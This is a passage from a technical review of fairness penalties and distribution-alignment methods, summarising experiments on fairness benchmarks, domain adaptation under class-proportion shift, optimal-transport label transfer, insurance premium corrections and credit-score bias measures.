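Risser and colleagues ran one experiment that can separate the two. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to tell 5 to 9 from 0 to 4. They assigned each image at random to one of two groups, so the groups had the same true base rate, and turned one group's images upside down. They then relabelled 65 per cent of the upside-down sevens in the training data as low digits and left the test labels correct.

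Without a penalty, the network learned the false labels. On the test images, its true-positive rate was 83 per cent for the upside-down group and 96 per cent for the other. With a W2 penalty on scores, the rates were 91 and 93 per cent. Accuracy rose from 92 to 93 per cent in the upside-down group and fell from 96 to 95 per cent in the other.

On the training images, however, the same penalty reduced agreement with the labels from 100 per cent in both groups to 94 and 96 per cent. A researcher with only the corrupted labels would have concluded that fairness required a large loss of accuracy, but there was almost no loss on the correct labels. The experiment confirms that a parity penalty can help when bias has distorted the records, but Risser and colleagues built the equal base rates into the data. Adult and German Credit have no second set of correct labels to check against.

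### Other penalties on the same data

More recent work compares several penalties within one experiment. Liu and colleagues proposed theirs in December 2025. Like maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), it compares the groups' average kernel vectors, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, but it uses the angle between them instead of the distance:

$$D_{CS} = -2\log\frac{\langle \mu_0,\mu_1\rangle}{\|\mu_0\|\,\|\mu_1\|}.$$

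They call it the Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser and compared it with four older penalties. One penalises the gap in mean scores. Another applies MMD to internal features. HSIC, a kernel measure, and the prejudice remover, which uses mutual information, both penalise statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. These are the results on Adult with men and women as groups, averaged over ten random splits:

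| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Mean gap | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The four older penalties nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates but widened the gap in true-positive rates. Unequal base rates make this likely. A group with base rate $p$ has a selection rate of

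$$p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)\times\text{FPR},$$

where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. Fewer women than men in Adult have high incomes, so equal selection rates require a higher true-positive rate for women, a higher false-positive rate, or both. The Cauchy-Schwarz model had nearly equal selection rates and nearly equal true-positive rates, so its false-positive rate must have been higher for women. It came close to equal opportunity but could not have satisfied equalised odds.

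The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest true-positive gap in all six comparisons, which used groups by sex and by race in each of three datasets: Adult, the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS and a newer census dataset. The prejudice remover had the smallest gap in selection rates in four of the six, so the best penalty depends on the criterion. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is also sensitive to its weight. On Adult, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the gap in selection rates from 6.7 to 2.8 percentage points, but raising it to 0.1 made the gap much larger.

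Liu and colleagues did not include a Wasserstein penalty, and comparing their results with those of Risser and colleagues would not show how the two penalties compare. Both papers trained small neural networks on Adult with the same groups, but the unpenalised network had an accuracy of 85.6 per cent in Liu and colleagues' paper and 82 per cent in Risser and colleagues'. That difference is about as large as the drop in accuracy from adding either penalty. Liu and colleagues' network was more accurate with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty than Risser and colleagues' network was without a penalty.

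The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, and researchers have tested so many methods on this dataset that some will do well by chance or because their designers tuned them to it. The prediction task is also artificial, since nobody uses census answers to decide who should have a high income. Success on Adult is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a lender's own applicants.

### Text classifiers

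Leteno and colleagues compare a Wasserstein penalty with adversarial training on text. They first train a small network to predict the sensitive attribute, then freeze it. While the main classifier trains, a critic estimates W1 between two distributions of feature pairs. The first pairs the two networks' internal features for the same text, and the second pairs their features for different texts at random. If the distributions match, the main classifier's features are independent of the features that predict the attribute.

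The experiments tested the method on Moji, a set of tweets in Standard American English and African American English with positive or negative sentiment, and on Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with 28 occupations. The fairness score is 100 minus the typical gap in true-positive rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Moji: accuracy | Moji: fairness | Bios: accuracy | Bios: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
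| No penalty | 72.3 | 61.2 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| Adversarial | 74.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Wasserstein | 75.2 | 91.4 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial, language model also trained | 75.6 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 90.6 |

Among the first three methods, which left the underlying language model, BERT, unchanged, the Wasserstein penalty was best on both datasets. The difference mostly disappeared when the adversarial method could also adjust BERT. Leteno and colleagues took most of the competing results from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the remaining gap.

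The penalty did not remove the sensitive attribute from the features. On Bios, a new classifier could still recover a person's gender from them 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent without the penalty. The occupation predictions became fairer, but someone who reused the features for another task could not assume the results would be fair.

Leteno and colleagues repeated the Bios experiment with features from a newer model based on Mistral-7B. Without a penalty, accuracy rose to 85.5 per cent, but the fairness score was 86.1, only one point higher than with BERT. The Wasserstein penalty raised the fairness score to 90.0 and reduced accuracy by 0.3 points. Adversarial training with balanced classes raised the score to 91.4 but reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

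The method needs few sensitive labels. For Bios, the attribute network used gender labels for 1 per cent of the training data. Training it on synthetic sentences from another dataset worked almost as well, with a fairness score of 88.9. When Leteno and colleagues removed gendered words from the source texts to make them less similar to Bios, the attribute network's accuracy on Bios was only about 75 per cent. Matching the two datasets' features with a second W1 penalty raised it to as much as 98 per cent.

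There is less evidence on matching within labels. To target equal opportunity, Leteno and colleagues restricted the penalty to texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, but the results hardly changed. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues trained a network with W2 penalties within each label and found that a higher weight reduced the disparities, but only on simulated data. Risser and colleagues describe matching within labels but report no results for it.

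These experiments support the claim that several penalties can reduce disparities, but they can't be used to rank the distances because none of them compares Wasserstein, sliced-Wasserstein, kernel and adversarial penalties under the same conditions.

### Levelling down

A fairness penalty falls by the same amount whether a model raises one group's scores or lowers the other's. It can also fall when the model becomes worse for everyone. Reaching equality by making some people worse off and no one better off is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, often unintentionally, and that enforcing group fairness has therefore caused avoidable harm.

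A strict egalitarian judges a distribution only by how equal it is, and so would have to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where everyone is better off but some more than others. The paper illustrates the problem with a boat that can be saved only by throwing someone overboard, where a strict egalitarian would have to prefer that every passenger die.

Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down might be better in one respect but wrong overall because it reduces welfare. Critics answer that it is not better in any respect. The paper cites Brown, who asks these critics to explain what being better "in a respect" means. This dispute is about whether equality has value in itself, and neither side has to defend a diagnostic model that becomes less accurate for every patient.

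What counts as a harm depends on the application. In medical diagnosis, patients in every group want an accurate result, so lower accuracy for all of them is clearly levelling down. In lending, the approval itself is a benefit. If a lender approves more women and fewer men, its predictions may become less accurate for both, but some women benefit from getting loans, while others may get loans they can't repay. Measured accuracy alone is not enough to determine who is worse off, and, as the MNIST experiment shows, the measurement may itself be wrong.

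*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) derives optimal decisions under several fairness constraints and identifies cases where a constraint makes certain subgroups significantly worse off.

### A benchmark for fairness without harm

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, measured how often this happens in image classification. Their condition is that a fairness method must not increase the error of any group compared with an ordinary model:

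$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{ordinary}}) \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

The condition can rule out parity altogether. If the ordinary model already has the lowest possible error in every group, any meaningful change to its predictions will make at least one group worse off.

Tan and colleagues therefore tuned the ordinary model carefully. They compared it with more than a dozen methods on seven datasets, using over 10,000 hours of GPU time. They measured performance by accuracy, or by AUC for the two medical datasets. The table counts the datasets on which selected methods had each outcome on test data:

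| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| MCDP | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

RandAugment randomly distorts the training images and has no fairness objective. FSCL brings the features of same-class images from different groups closer together, and LAFTR uses adversarial training. The benchmark does not include a Wasserstein penalty. The most similar methods it includes are MCDP and GapReg, which add a penalty for disparities between groups to the training loss.

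Across all the methods, both groups did worse than with the ordinary model in 39 of the 90 combinations of method and dataset, and both did better in 29. These counts don't reflect the size of the changes, many of which were well under one percentage point, though some were substantial. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with younger and older patients as groups, GapReg raised the demographic parity score from 81 to 97 out of 100, but the AUC for detecting malignant lesions fell from 84.7 to 82.6 per cent in the worse-served group and from 88.8 to 85.6 per cent in the other. Skin cancer is more common in older people, so there is little reason to want equal shares of positive diagnoses in the two groups.

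RandAugment has a perfect record, but a method gets credit for helping both groups even if it helps the better-off group more. RandAugment widened the accuracy gap between groups on five of the seven datasets, usually by a small amount. On HAM10000, for example, the gap in AUC grew from 4.1 to 5.0 points. RandAugment is still a good way to improve a model without harming either group.

Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. In the benchmark, Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation data and then checked the outcome on test data. A method called DFR improved both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the test sets. Apart from RandAugment, the methods had the same outcome on validation and test data only about half the time. The optimiser and learning rate also affected both accuracy and fairness. A paper that tunes its own method but uses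 fixed settings for the ordinary model can therefore report a fairness gain that comes from the tuning.

Tan and colleagues then tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without further training. Larger models were more accurate on average but not reliably fairer. In the LLaVA family, the average accuracy gap between groups rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points as the model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points between 4 and 27 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Tan and colleagues did not apply a distribution-matching penalty to any of them.

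Near-constant decisions probably occur here too. The task in the Facet dataset is to predict whether a person's face is visible, which is true of about 33 per cent of the images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had an accuracy of 33.1 per cent and a demographic parity score of 98.9. A version of CLIP with a debiasing method had an accuracy of 33.3 per cent and a score of 99.8. A model that answered "visible" almost every time would get about the same results. Even the ordinary trained model had an accuracy of only 67.6 per cent, about the same as always answering "not visible", so this dataset provides very little evidence about how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer.

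## Domain adaptation experiments with matched and mismatched classes

On standard image benchmarks, alignment methods have raised accuracy on unlabelled target data by 20 percentage points or more. However, most of these benchmarks have similar class proportions in both domains, and the largest gains came from networks that transferred poorly without alignment. With a stronger pretrained model or different class proportions, the gains have often been smaller, and alignment has sometimes reduced accuracy.

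### Early results on digits, objects and street scenes

Lee and colleagues tested their sliced-Wasserstein method in 2019 on several tasks. In VisDA, the source was 152,397 rendered images of 3D models and the target was 55,388 real photographs, in 12 classes. The table shows target accuracy in per cent:

| Method | House numbers to handwritten digits | Synthetic to real traffic signs | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
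| No adaptation | 67.1 | 85.1 | 52.4 |
| MMD | 71.1 | 91.1 | 61.1 |
| Adversarial domain classifier | 71.1 | 88.7 | 57.4 |
| Two classifiers, compared image by image | 96.2 | 94.4 | 71.9 |
| Two classifiers, sliced distance | 98.9 | 98.6 | 76.4 |

The last two methods differ mainly in how they measure disagreement between the classifiers, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the sliced distance works for this purpose. The sliced distance ignores which output belongs to which image, which is a weakness in theory but did no visible harm here. But both methods compare two classifiers on the same target images, so their success doesn't show that matching source features to target features works. The closest test of feature matching with a Wasserstein distance was DeepJDOT, which reached 96.7 per cent on the first task.

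The two methods that matched features across domains, MMD and the adversarial domain classifier, raised average accuracy on VisDA but greatly reduced accuracy on some classes. Accuracy on plants fell from 81 per cent without adaptation to 50 per cent with MMD and 52 per cent with the domain classifier, and accuracy on cars fell from 59 per cent to 42 and 44 per cent respectively. Both two-classifier methods improved accuracy on every class.

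Lee and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score divides the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap by their combined area, then averages over classes. The source was 24,966 scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and the target was photographs of real streets. With an older network, VGG-16, adaptation raised the score from 24.9 to 39.9. The same network scored 60.5 when trained on labelled street photographs, so adaptation closed about 42 per cent of the gap. With the stronger ResNet-101, adaptation raised the score from 36.6 to 44.5 and closed about 29 per cent of the corresponding gap.

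Changing the network raised the score by 11.7 points without any adaptation, and it roughly halved the gain from adaptation. With a second synthetic source, Synthia, the gain from adaptation also fell, from 23.3 to 9.5 points.

### Stronger pretrained models

More recent comparisons show the same trend. *PAS* (2026), a paper on predicting target accuracy before adapting, cites a 2022 study in which the best pretraining, with no access to the target domain, outperformed the best adaptation methods. With a modern pretrained network, older adaptation methods did better than newer ones. No method was best on every benchmark, and adaptation sometimes reduced accuracy.

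*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) proposes an alignment method whose advantage is greatest when the network learns from scratch. With pretrained weights, a comparison model based on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, was more accurate in single-source tests. According to *PAS*, however, one study found that without pretraining, none of the adaptation methods it considered beat a model trained only on the source domain.

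Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, ran a similar test on text. They froze several pretrained language models and trained a small network on top to classify the sentiment of shop and restaurant reviews. The targets were film reviews, which resemble the source, and financial news, which doesn't. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages F1 over classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. F1 combines recall, the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly, with precision, the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

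On film reviews, no alignment method made a difference of more than 0.006 for any model, and plain training was always best or tied for best. Results on financial news varied much more:

| Method | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| Adversarial | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| Adversarial and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |

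Tran and colleagues suggest that adversarial alignment erased some of what FinBERT had already learned from financial text, and that alignment helps mainly when the pretrained model has not learned about the target domain.

This is plausible, but the financial test had only 93 texts, and most of these results come from a single run. FinBERT's drop of 0.106 amounts to roughly ten texts. The smallest model also started below 0.38, the score it would have got by labelling every text positive, so it had a lot of room to improve. The order of training could matter more than the alignment method. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with all the losses scored 0.944 on financial news if it had first been adapted to film reviews, but only 0.428 if it had not.

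### Cutting half of the source classes

To test the effect of class proportions, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30 per cent of the source images from the first half of the classes and left the target data unchanged. Their method adds class weights to an adversarial domain classifier and does not use a Wasserstein distance, but the lower bounds on error apply to any method that matches features closely enough.

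The method estimates the class weights and updates them after each pass through the data, as described earlier. For each batch of $s$ source and $s$ target images, it trains the domain classifier $d$ to reduce
$$-\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big[w_{y_i}\log d(z_i^S)+\log\big(1-d(z_i^T)\big)\Big],$$
where $z_i^S$ and $z_i^T$ are source and target features and $w_{y_i}$ is the weight of the source image's class. It trains the feature extractor to increase the same quantity. If the weights are accurate, the weighted source data has the same class proportions as the target data, so the feature extractor doesn't have to compensate for a difference in proportions. The label classifier's loss gives every class equal total importance. The extra computation is negligible.

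The table shows target accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Cut" marks the tasks with fewer source images in half of the classes.

| Task | No adaptation | Adversarial | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, cut | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.39 | 61.88 | 63.52 | 64.19 |
| VisDA, cut | 49.02 | 52.85 | 60.18 | 62.10 |
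| Office-Home, cut | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On VisDA, cutting images from the classes reduced the accuracy of ordinary adversarial alignment by 9 points. It didn't reduce the accuracy of the model without adaptation, so losing the images can't have mattered much in itself. The drop came from matching a source and a target with different class proportions. Estimated weights recovered 7.3 of the 9 points. On the cut version of Office-Home, unweighted alignment barely helped.

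In an experiment on the cut digits, applying the true weights only to the domain classifier's loss raised accuracy from 83.2 to 94.4 per cent, while applying them only to the label classifier's loss raised it to 84.5 per cent. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from changing the distributions that the method matched.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also made 100 tasks from two digit datasets by dropping random subsets of classes from one domain. The weighted version outperformed the unweighted one on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and its advantage grew with the difference in class proportions. Another method already matches classes to some extent, because it gives the domain classifier the model's predictions as well as its features. Adding weights to it helped on 94 tasks, but by only 2.3 points on average. Weights also improved a kernel method related to MMD.

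On the cut digits, the accuracy of unweighted alignment rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while the accuracy of weighted alignment kept improving. Early in training, matching the features more closely removes differences in style between the domains. Later, unweighted accuracy falls because the main difference left is in the class proportions, and the network can match the features more closely only by giving some target images of one digit the features of another. If the ten digits were equally common before the cut, the two domains' class proportions differ by a total variation of 0.27. By the lower bound, a model with no source errors and perfectly matched features would then be wrong on at least 27 per cent of the target. The adversarial model's best error was 17 per cent, so its features probably didn't match perfectly at that point.

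The published figures understate this problem because each is the highest test accuracy measured at the end of any training pass. Someone without target labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

### When a rare class has too little mass

In *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026) tested optimal transport without training a network. They used features from a fixed network to compute a transport plan from labelled source points to unlabelled target points, then gave each target point the label of the class that sent it the most mass. Any errors therefore had to come from the plan or the fixed features.

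The usual transport plan gives every source point the same mass, so a class can supply only its share of the source. Suppose the source catalogue is 95 per cent kettles and 5 per cent toasters, while the target snapshots are half kettles and half toasters. Toaster snapshots must receive 50 per cent of the mass, but catalogue toasters hold only 5 per cent. Under strict transport, the other 45 per cent must come from kettles, so most toaster snapshots are labelled "kettle", even if the features separate the two classes perfectly.

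The first test used biological data covering seven cell types. The source was gene activity in individual cells separated from tissue, and the target was a different kind of measurement, made on intact slices of the same tissue. The largest class in the source, a group of immune cells, had a recall of 0.95 but a precision of only 0.19. The method rarely predicted endothelial cells, which line blood vessels and were rare in the source, but was right when it did (recall 0.05, precision 1.00).

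If poor features were the cause, we would expect the mislabelled cells to go to the most similar class. In 30 of 33 cases, the class that received most of them was the largest in the source, and it was never the most similar. A similar class may have no mass left for them because its own target points already account for all of it.

The second test used Office-Home, where Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues could vary how common each of the 65 classes was. They again found that the displaced mass tended to go to classes with more mass available, even after controlling for similarity.

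These errors are hard to detect. In 30 of the 33 cases the plan was confidently wrong, with 85 per cent of its normal confidence, and five methods for detecting errors from its output almost always missed them.

The correction is to divide the target's proportions among the source points. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the target and has $n_k$ source points, each of those points gets a mass of $\pi_k/n_k$. This is equivalent to the class weights in the adversarial method. The table shows the results with the true proportions and with several estimates:

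| How the source mass is set | Cells: macro-F1 | Cells: accuracy | Office-Home: macro-F1 | Office-Home: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mass for every point | 0.322 | 0.393 | 0.359 | 0.437 |
| Same mass for every class | 0.512 | 0.557 | 0.396 | 0.448 |
| Confusion-matrix estimate | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.421 | 0.486 |
| Transport-based estimate | 0.505 | 0.595 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | 0.556 | 0.616 | 0.428 | 0.518 |
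| True target proportions | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.515 | 0.606 |

Replacing the default proportions with the true ones nearly doubled macro-F1 on cells, from 0.322 to 0.623. The best estimate of the proportions for cells came from labelling each target point by a vote of its nearest source points and counting the labels. It closed 69 per cent of the accuracy gap between the default and the true proportions. The best estimate on Office-Home closed 59 per cent. In macro-F1, the best estimates closed about 78 per cent of the gap on cells and 48 per cent on Office-Home.

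The confusion-matrix method, on which Tachet des Combes and colleagues based theirs, closed only 18 per cent of the accuracy gap on cells. It assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, which is not true when the measuring technique changes. In the adversarial method, the features can at least adapt during training to make the assumption more accurate. Rough estimates can still be useful, since one that was 30 per cent of the way from the source's class proportions to the target's gave half of the full benefit.

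Other changes to the plan helped less. On Office-Home, using the true proportions raised average recall by 0.37 for classes with fewer than 0.15 source examples per target example. Relaxing the mass constraints as far as possible, the approach behind unbalanced transport, raised it by 0.21. With relaxed constraints, the plan doesn't have to match the source's proportions fully, but the relaxation doesn't specify where the mass should go instead. Once the proportions were right, the degree of relaxation made no clear difference. As a control, Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues assigned the corrected masses to the wrong classes, which gave worse results than making no correction.

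The correction can also do harm, because it moves mass from one class to another and can lower recall for classes that already had enough. On Office-Home, the change in recall ranged from a gain of 0.47 for the classes with the fewest source examples per target example to a loss of 0.18 for those with the most. On cells, it ranged from a gain of 0.53 to a loss of 0.36. Giving every class the same mass is especially risky when the target is unbalanced. On one set of tissue data, it improved average recall but reduced accuracy from 0.477 to 0.346, because recall on the most common target class fell from 0.47 to 0.07.

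The errors that remained after the correction depended on how well the features separated the classes, and hardly at all on how common the classes were. Better features and better proportions therefore solve different problems. Transport may also be a poor choice for rare classes, since on two of three cell datasets a vote among nearest neighbours found more of their members than any way of reading labels from the uncorrected plan. The evidence on cells is limited because the main dataset had only three combinations of tissue sample and cell type with too little mass. The experiments also don't show what happens when a network learns from a faulty plan, as in DeepJDOT, though it would then be training on the wrong labels.

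Reweighting source points cannot help with a class that exists only in the target, because the source has no points from that class. In *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, Ren, Guo and Yan (2026) try to detect classes that exist in only one domain. Many earlier methods treat these classes as outliers, which fails if a shared class differs more between domains than it differs from an unshared class. For example, catalogue photos of kettles might look more like snapshots of teapots than snapshots of kettles. Ren and colleagues assume only that, within a small neighbourhood, members of a shared class are closer to each other than to other points. They relax the mass constraints, block transport between points with different labels, and use the amount of mass each point exchanges to decide whether its class is shared.

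### How strongly to align

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the weight on an alignment penalty over a wide range. They used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They studied domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several labelled domains without any target data, labelled or unlabelled. The penalty compared images of the same class across the source domains, so differences in class proportions were not the issue.

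| Weight on the penalty | Distance within classes | Accuracy at guessing the domain from features | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At the highest weight, the penalty reduced the distance to almost zero, as intended, and the features contained almost no information about which of the three source domains an image came from. But target accuracy was close to the 14 per cent expected from guessing among seven classes. The penalty probably pushed the network towards giving every image the same features.

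The best setting improved accuracy by only about 2.5 points, while a poor one could reduce it by 73. The sweep used a single split of PACS, so the best weight of 0.01 is unlikely to be best for other data or for a penalty on a different scale.

Accuracy depends on which classes and domains a method aligns, as well as how strongly it aligns them. In a separate PACS experiment, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues divided the network into several "experts", with a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given image. Aligning every class across every pair of source domains gave an accuracy of 87.1 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent without alignment. Aligning only the classes and domains that an expert handles gave 90.9 per cent. Without the penalties that encourage confident and balanced routing, selective alignment reached only 89.0 per cent.

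The same work includes one of the few direct comparisons between distances. With the rest of the method unchanged, using a smoothed transport cost instead of MMD raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 points on each of four benchmarks, but training took about three times as long. The transport version was the main one, so it may have been tuned more carefully.

In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of object detection across domains, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) also warn that strong alignment can erase structure the task needs. Aligning whole images can make objects look more like their backgrounds and so harder to detect.

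### Why a falling distance is not enough

In the PACS sweep, the lowest weight cut the distance by more than half without changing accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 reduced the distance by only another 0.004 but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, so the distance could not have been used to find the best setting.

Conversely, correcting the source mass can change which classes the plan matches while leaving the overall alignment nearly the same. In one of Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues' experiments, the correction raised recall on endothelial cells from 0.04 to 0.54. A measure of how thoroughly the two domains mixed, for which 0.5 is perfect, rose only from 0.35 to 0.39.

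Distance before adaptation can also be a poor guide to how well a model will transfer. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *MASH-Bench*, combined four databases of mass shootings in the United States and trained models to identify the incidents with the most victims. The models did worst on the largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, although the largest MMD was between two of the others. The average W1 distance between individual variables was largest for the archive, but the main cause of failure seems to have been missing data. The archive has no data on five of the variables, and when Sharma and Sharma hid the same five in the other databases, recall on those databases fell to zero.

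They also tried three adaptation methods on the archive. Adversarial training raised recall by 0.28, but precision stayed very low. Reweighting the source examples and matching the covariances of the variables both gave a recall of zero. A distance penalty can't restore information that the target doesn't contain. The recall and precision estimates are very uncertain, though, because only 2 or 11 of the archive's 6,162 incidents belonged to the most severe class, depending on the definition.

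### Choosing the weight without target labels

A user trains models with several penalty weights, including zero, and needs a score to choose among them. Accuracy on held-out source data is easy to compute but may not reflect accuracy on the target. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared several other scores that don't use target labels.

Importance weighting measures accuracy on source data, but gives a source example more weight if similar examples are common in the target. A variant called deep embedded validation does this with the model's features. If alignment has made the two feature distributions identical, every example has the same weight, and the score equals ordinary source accuracy. In the example where kettles make up 95 per cent of the catalogue but half of the snapshots, a model with no source errors would score 100 per cent and still be wrong on at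 least 45 per cent of the target.

Prediction entropy measures how uncertain a model is about target examples, so it favours the most confident model even when that model is wrong. A model that confidently labelled every target example a kettle would get a perfect score, and the transport experiments show that confident errors are common when class proportions differ.

Circular validation adapts from source to target and labels the target with the resulting model. It then treats those labels as true, adapts back to the source and checks the result against the real source labels. This can reveal an adaptation that loses information, but it can miss one that swaps two classes, because adapting back may swap them back. The method also requires training twice, so Lalou and colleagues did not use it for neural networks.

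Their benchmark covers 20 methods that don't use neural networks, including several based on optimal transport, and three that do. Across images, text, biomedical and tabular data, they found a clear gap between choosing settings with these scores and choosing them with target labels. They also cite earlier benchmarks in which neural adaptation methods did much worse when tuned without target labels. Even their results may be slightly optimistic, because they chose the best score for each method by its average target accuracy over the real datasets.

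No single score is reliable, so it helps to look for several warning signs, such as a drop in source accuracy or a class that disappears from the target predictions as the penalty weight increases. If the penalty improves one score but not another, a weight of zero is a reasonable default when the pretrained model is strong.

Labelling a small random sample of the target is a more dependable check. With 100 labelled examples, an accuracy of about 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 points, so the sample can easily reveal a collapse like the one on PACS but can't confirm a gain of 2.5 points. The sample may also include only one or two members of a rare class, so checking the classes that alignment is most likely to harm requires deliberately labelling more examples from them.

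## Case studies and audits of who is affected

Benchmark experiments mostly report group averages, but an insurer or a lender also needs to know whose price or decision a correction would change. Researchers have studied this question in demonstrations on existing insurance, credit and census data. None of these studies documents a deployed model or follows people whose premiums or loans depended on one.

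### Motor insurance premiums

Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, used real motor insurance policies, with 7,973 men and 4,464 women as main drivers. They predicted each driver's probability of making a claim within a year. If every claim costs the same, the premium needed to cover expected claims is proportional to this probability. About 8.9 per cent of the men and 8.2 per cent of the women made a claim.

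The simplest correction multiplies each group's predictions by a constant so that the averages match. With these claim rates, women's premiums would rise by 5.8 per cent and men's would fall by 3 per cent. (The paper's results table uses larger factors, a rise of 11 per cent and a fall of 6 per cent, and doesn't explain the difference.)

The barycentre formula instead corrects each prediction according to its rank within the group, without changing total premiums. The table shows the corrected probabilities for drivers who started at 10 or 20 per cent:

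| Prediction model | Men, from 10% | Women, from 10% | Men, from 20% | Women, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.83% | 10.38% | 19.50% | 20.77% |
| Gradient boosting | 9.66% | 10.49% | 18.68% | 21.63% |
| Random forest | 8.92% | 12.80% | 18.26% | 21.12% |

In every case shown, women pay more and men pay less, although women make fewer claims. The size of the change depends heavily on the prediction model. A woman who starts at 10 per cent pays about 4 per cent more with logistic regression and 28 per cent more with a random forest.

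For age, even the direction of the change depends on the model. When the groups were drivers over 65 and everyone else, an older driver's prediction of 20 per cent became 19.8 per cent with logistic regression, 23.8 per cent with gradient boosting and 12.5 per cent with a random forest. In a separate test on young drivers, logistic regression's prediction fell from 5 to 3.6 per cent for a low-risk driver but rose from 20 to 21.8 per cent for a high-risk one. Multiplying by a constant factor would have lowered both by 26 per cent. The barycentre formula raises a prediction whenever people of the same rank in the other group have higher predictions. Few drivers have predictions as high as 20 per cent, so these results may be noisy, and Charpentier and colleagues give no margins of error.

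### Credit scores

Two papers on credit models come from researchers at the US lender Discover Financial Services. In one of them, *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) split W1 into two parts, one favouring each group. Suppose two men score 0.2 and 0.8 and two women score 0.3 and 0.5. Matching the men to the women moves one man up by 0.1 and the other down by 0.3. The average move, W1, is 0.2, of which 0.15 favours men and 0.05 favours women. A lender with a high threshold would favour men, and one with a low threshold would favour women.

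Miroshnikov and colleagues also measure which inputs cause the gap between groups. For each input, they calculate how much it adds to each person's score, then compute W1 between the two groups' distributions of those contributions. These distances may not add up to the overall distance. If income adds 0.1 more to every man's score and payment history adds 0.1 more to every woman's, each input has a distance of 0.1, but the final scores may not differ at all. To get values that do add up, they use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs.

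The 2025 paper, *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, corrects an existing score $f_*$ by subtracting a weighted sum of other functions of the applicant's features:

$$f_\theta(x) = f_*(x) - \theta \cdot w(x).$$

For a model made of many decision trees, the functions $w$ can be the outputs of individual trees. Gradient descent adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise prediction error plus a penalty such as W1. The lender doesn't have to retrain the original model, so it can quickly produce versions with different trade-offs between accuracy and parity.

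The 2020 paper applies its measure to a public dataset, and the 2025 paper tests its correction on synthetic and real-world datasets. Neither paper reports on a credit model in use.

### The same distributions from different pairings

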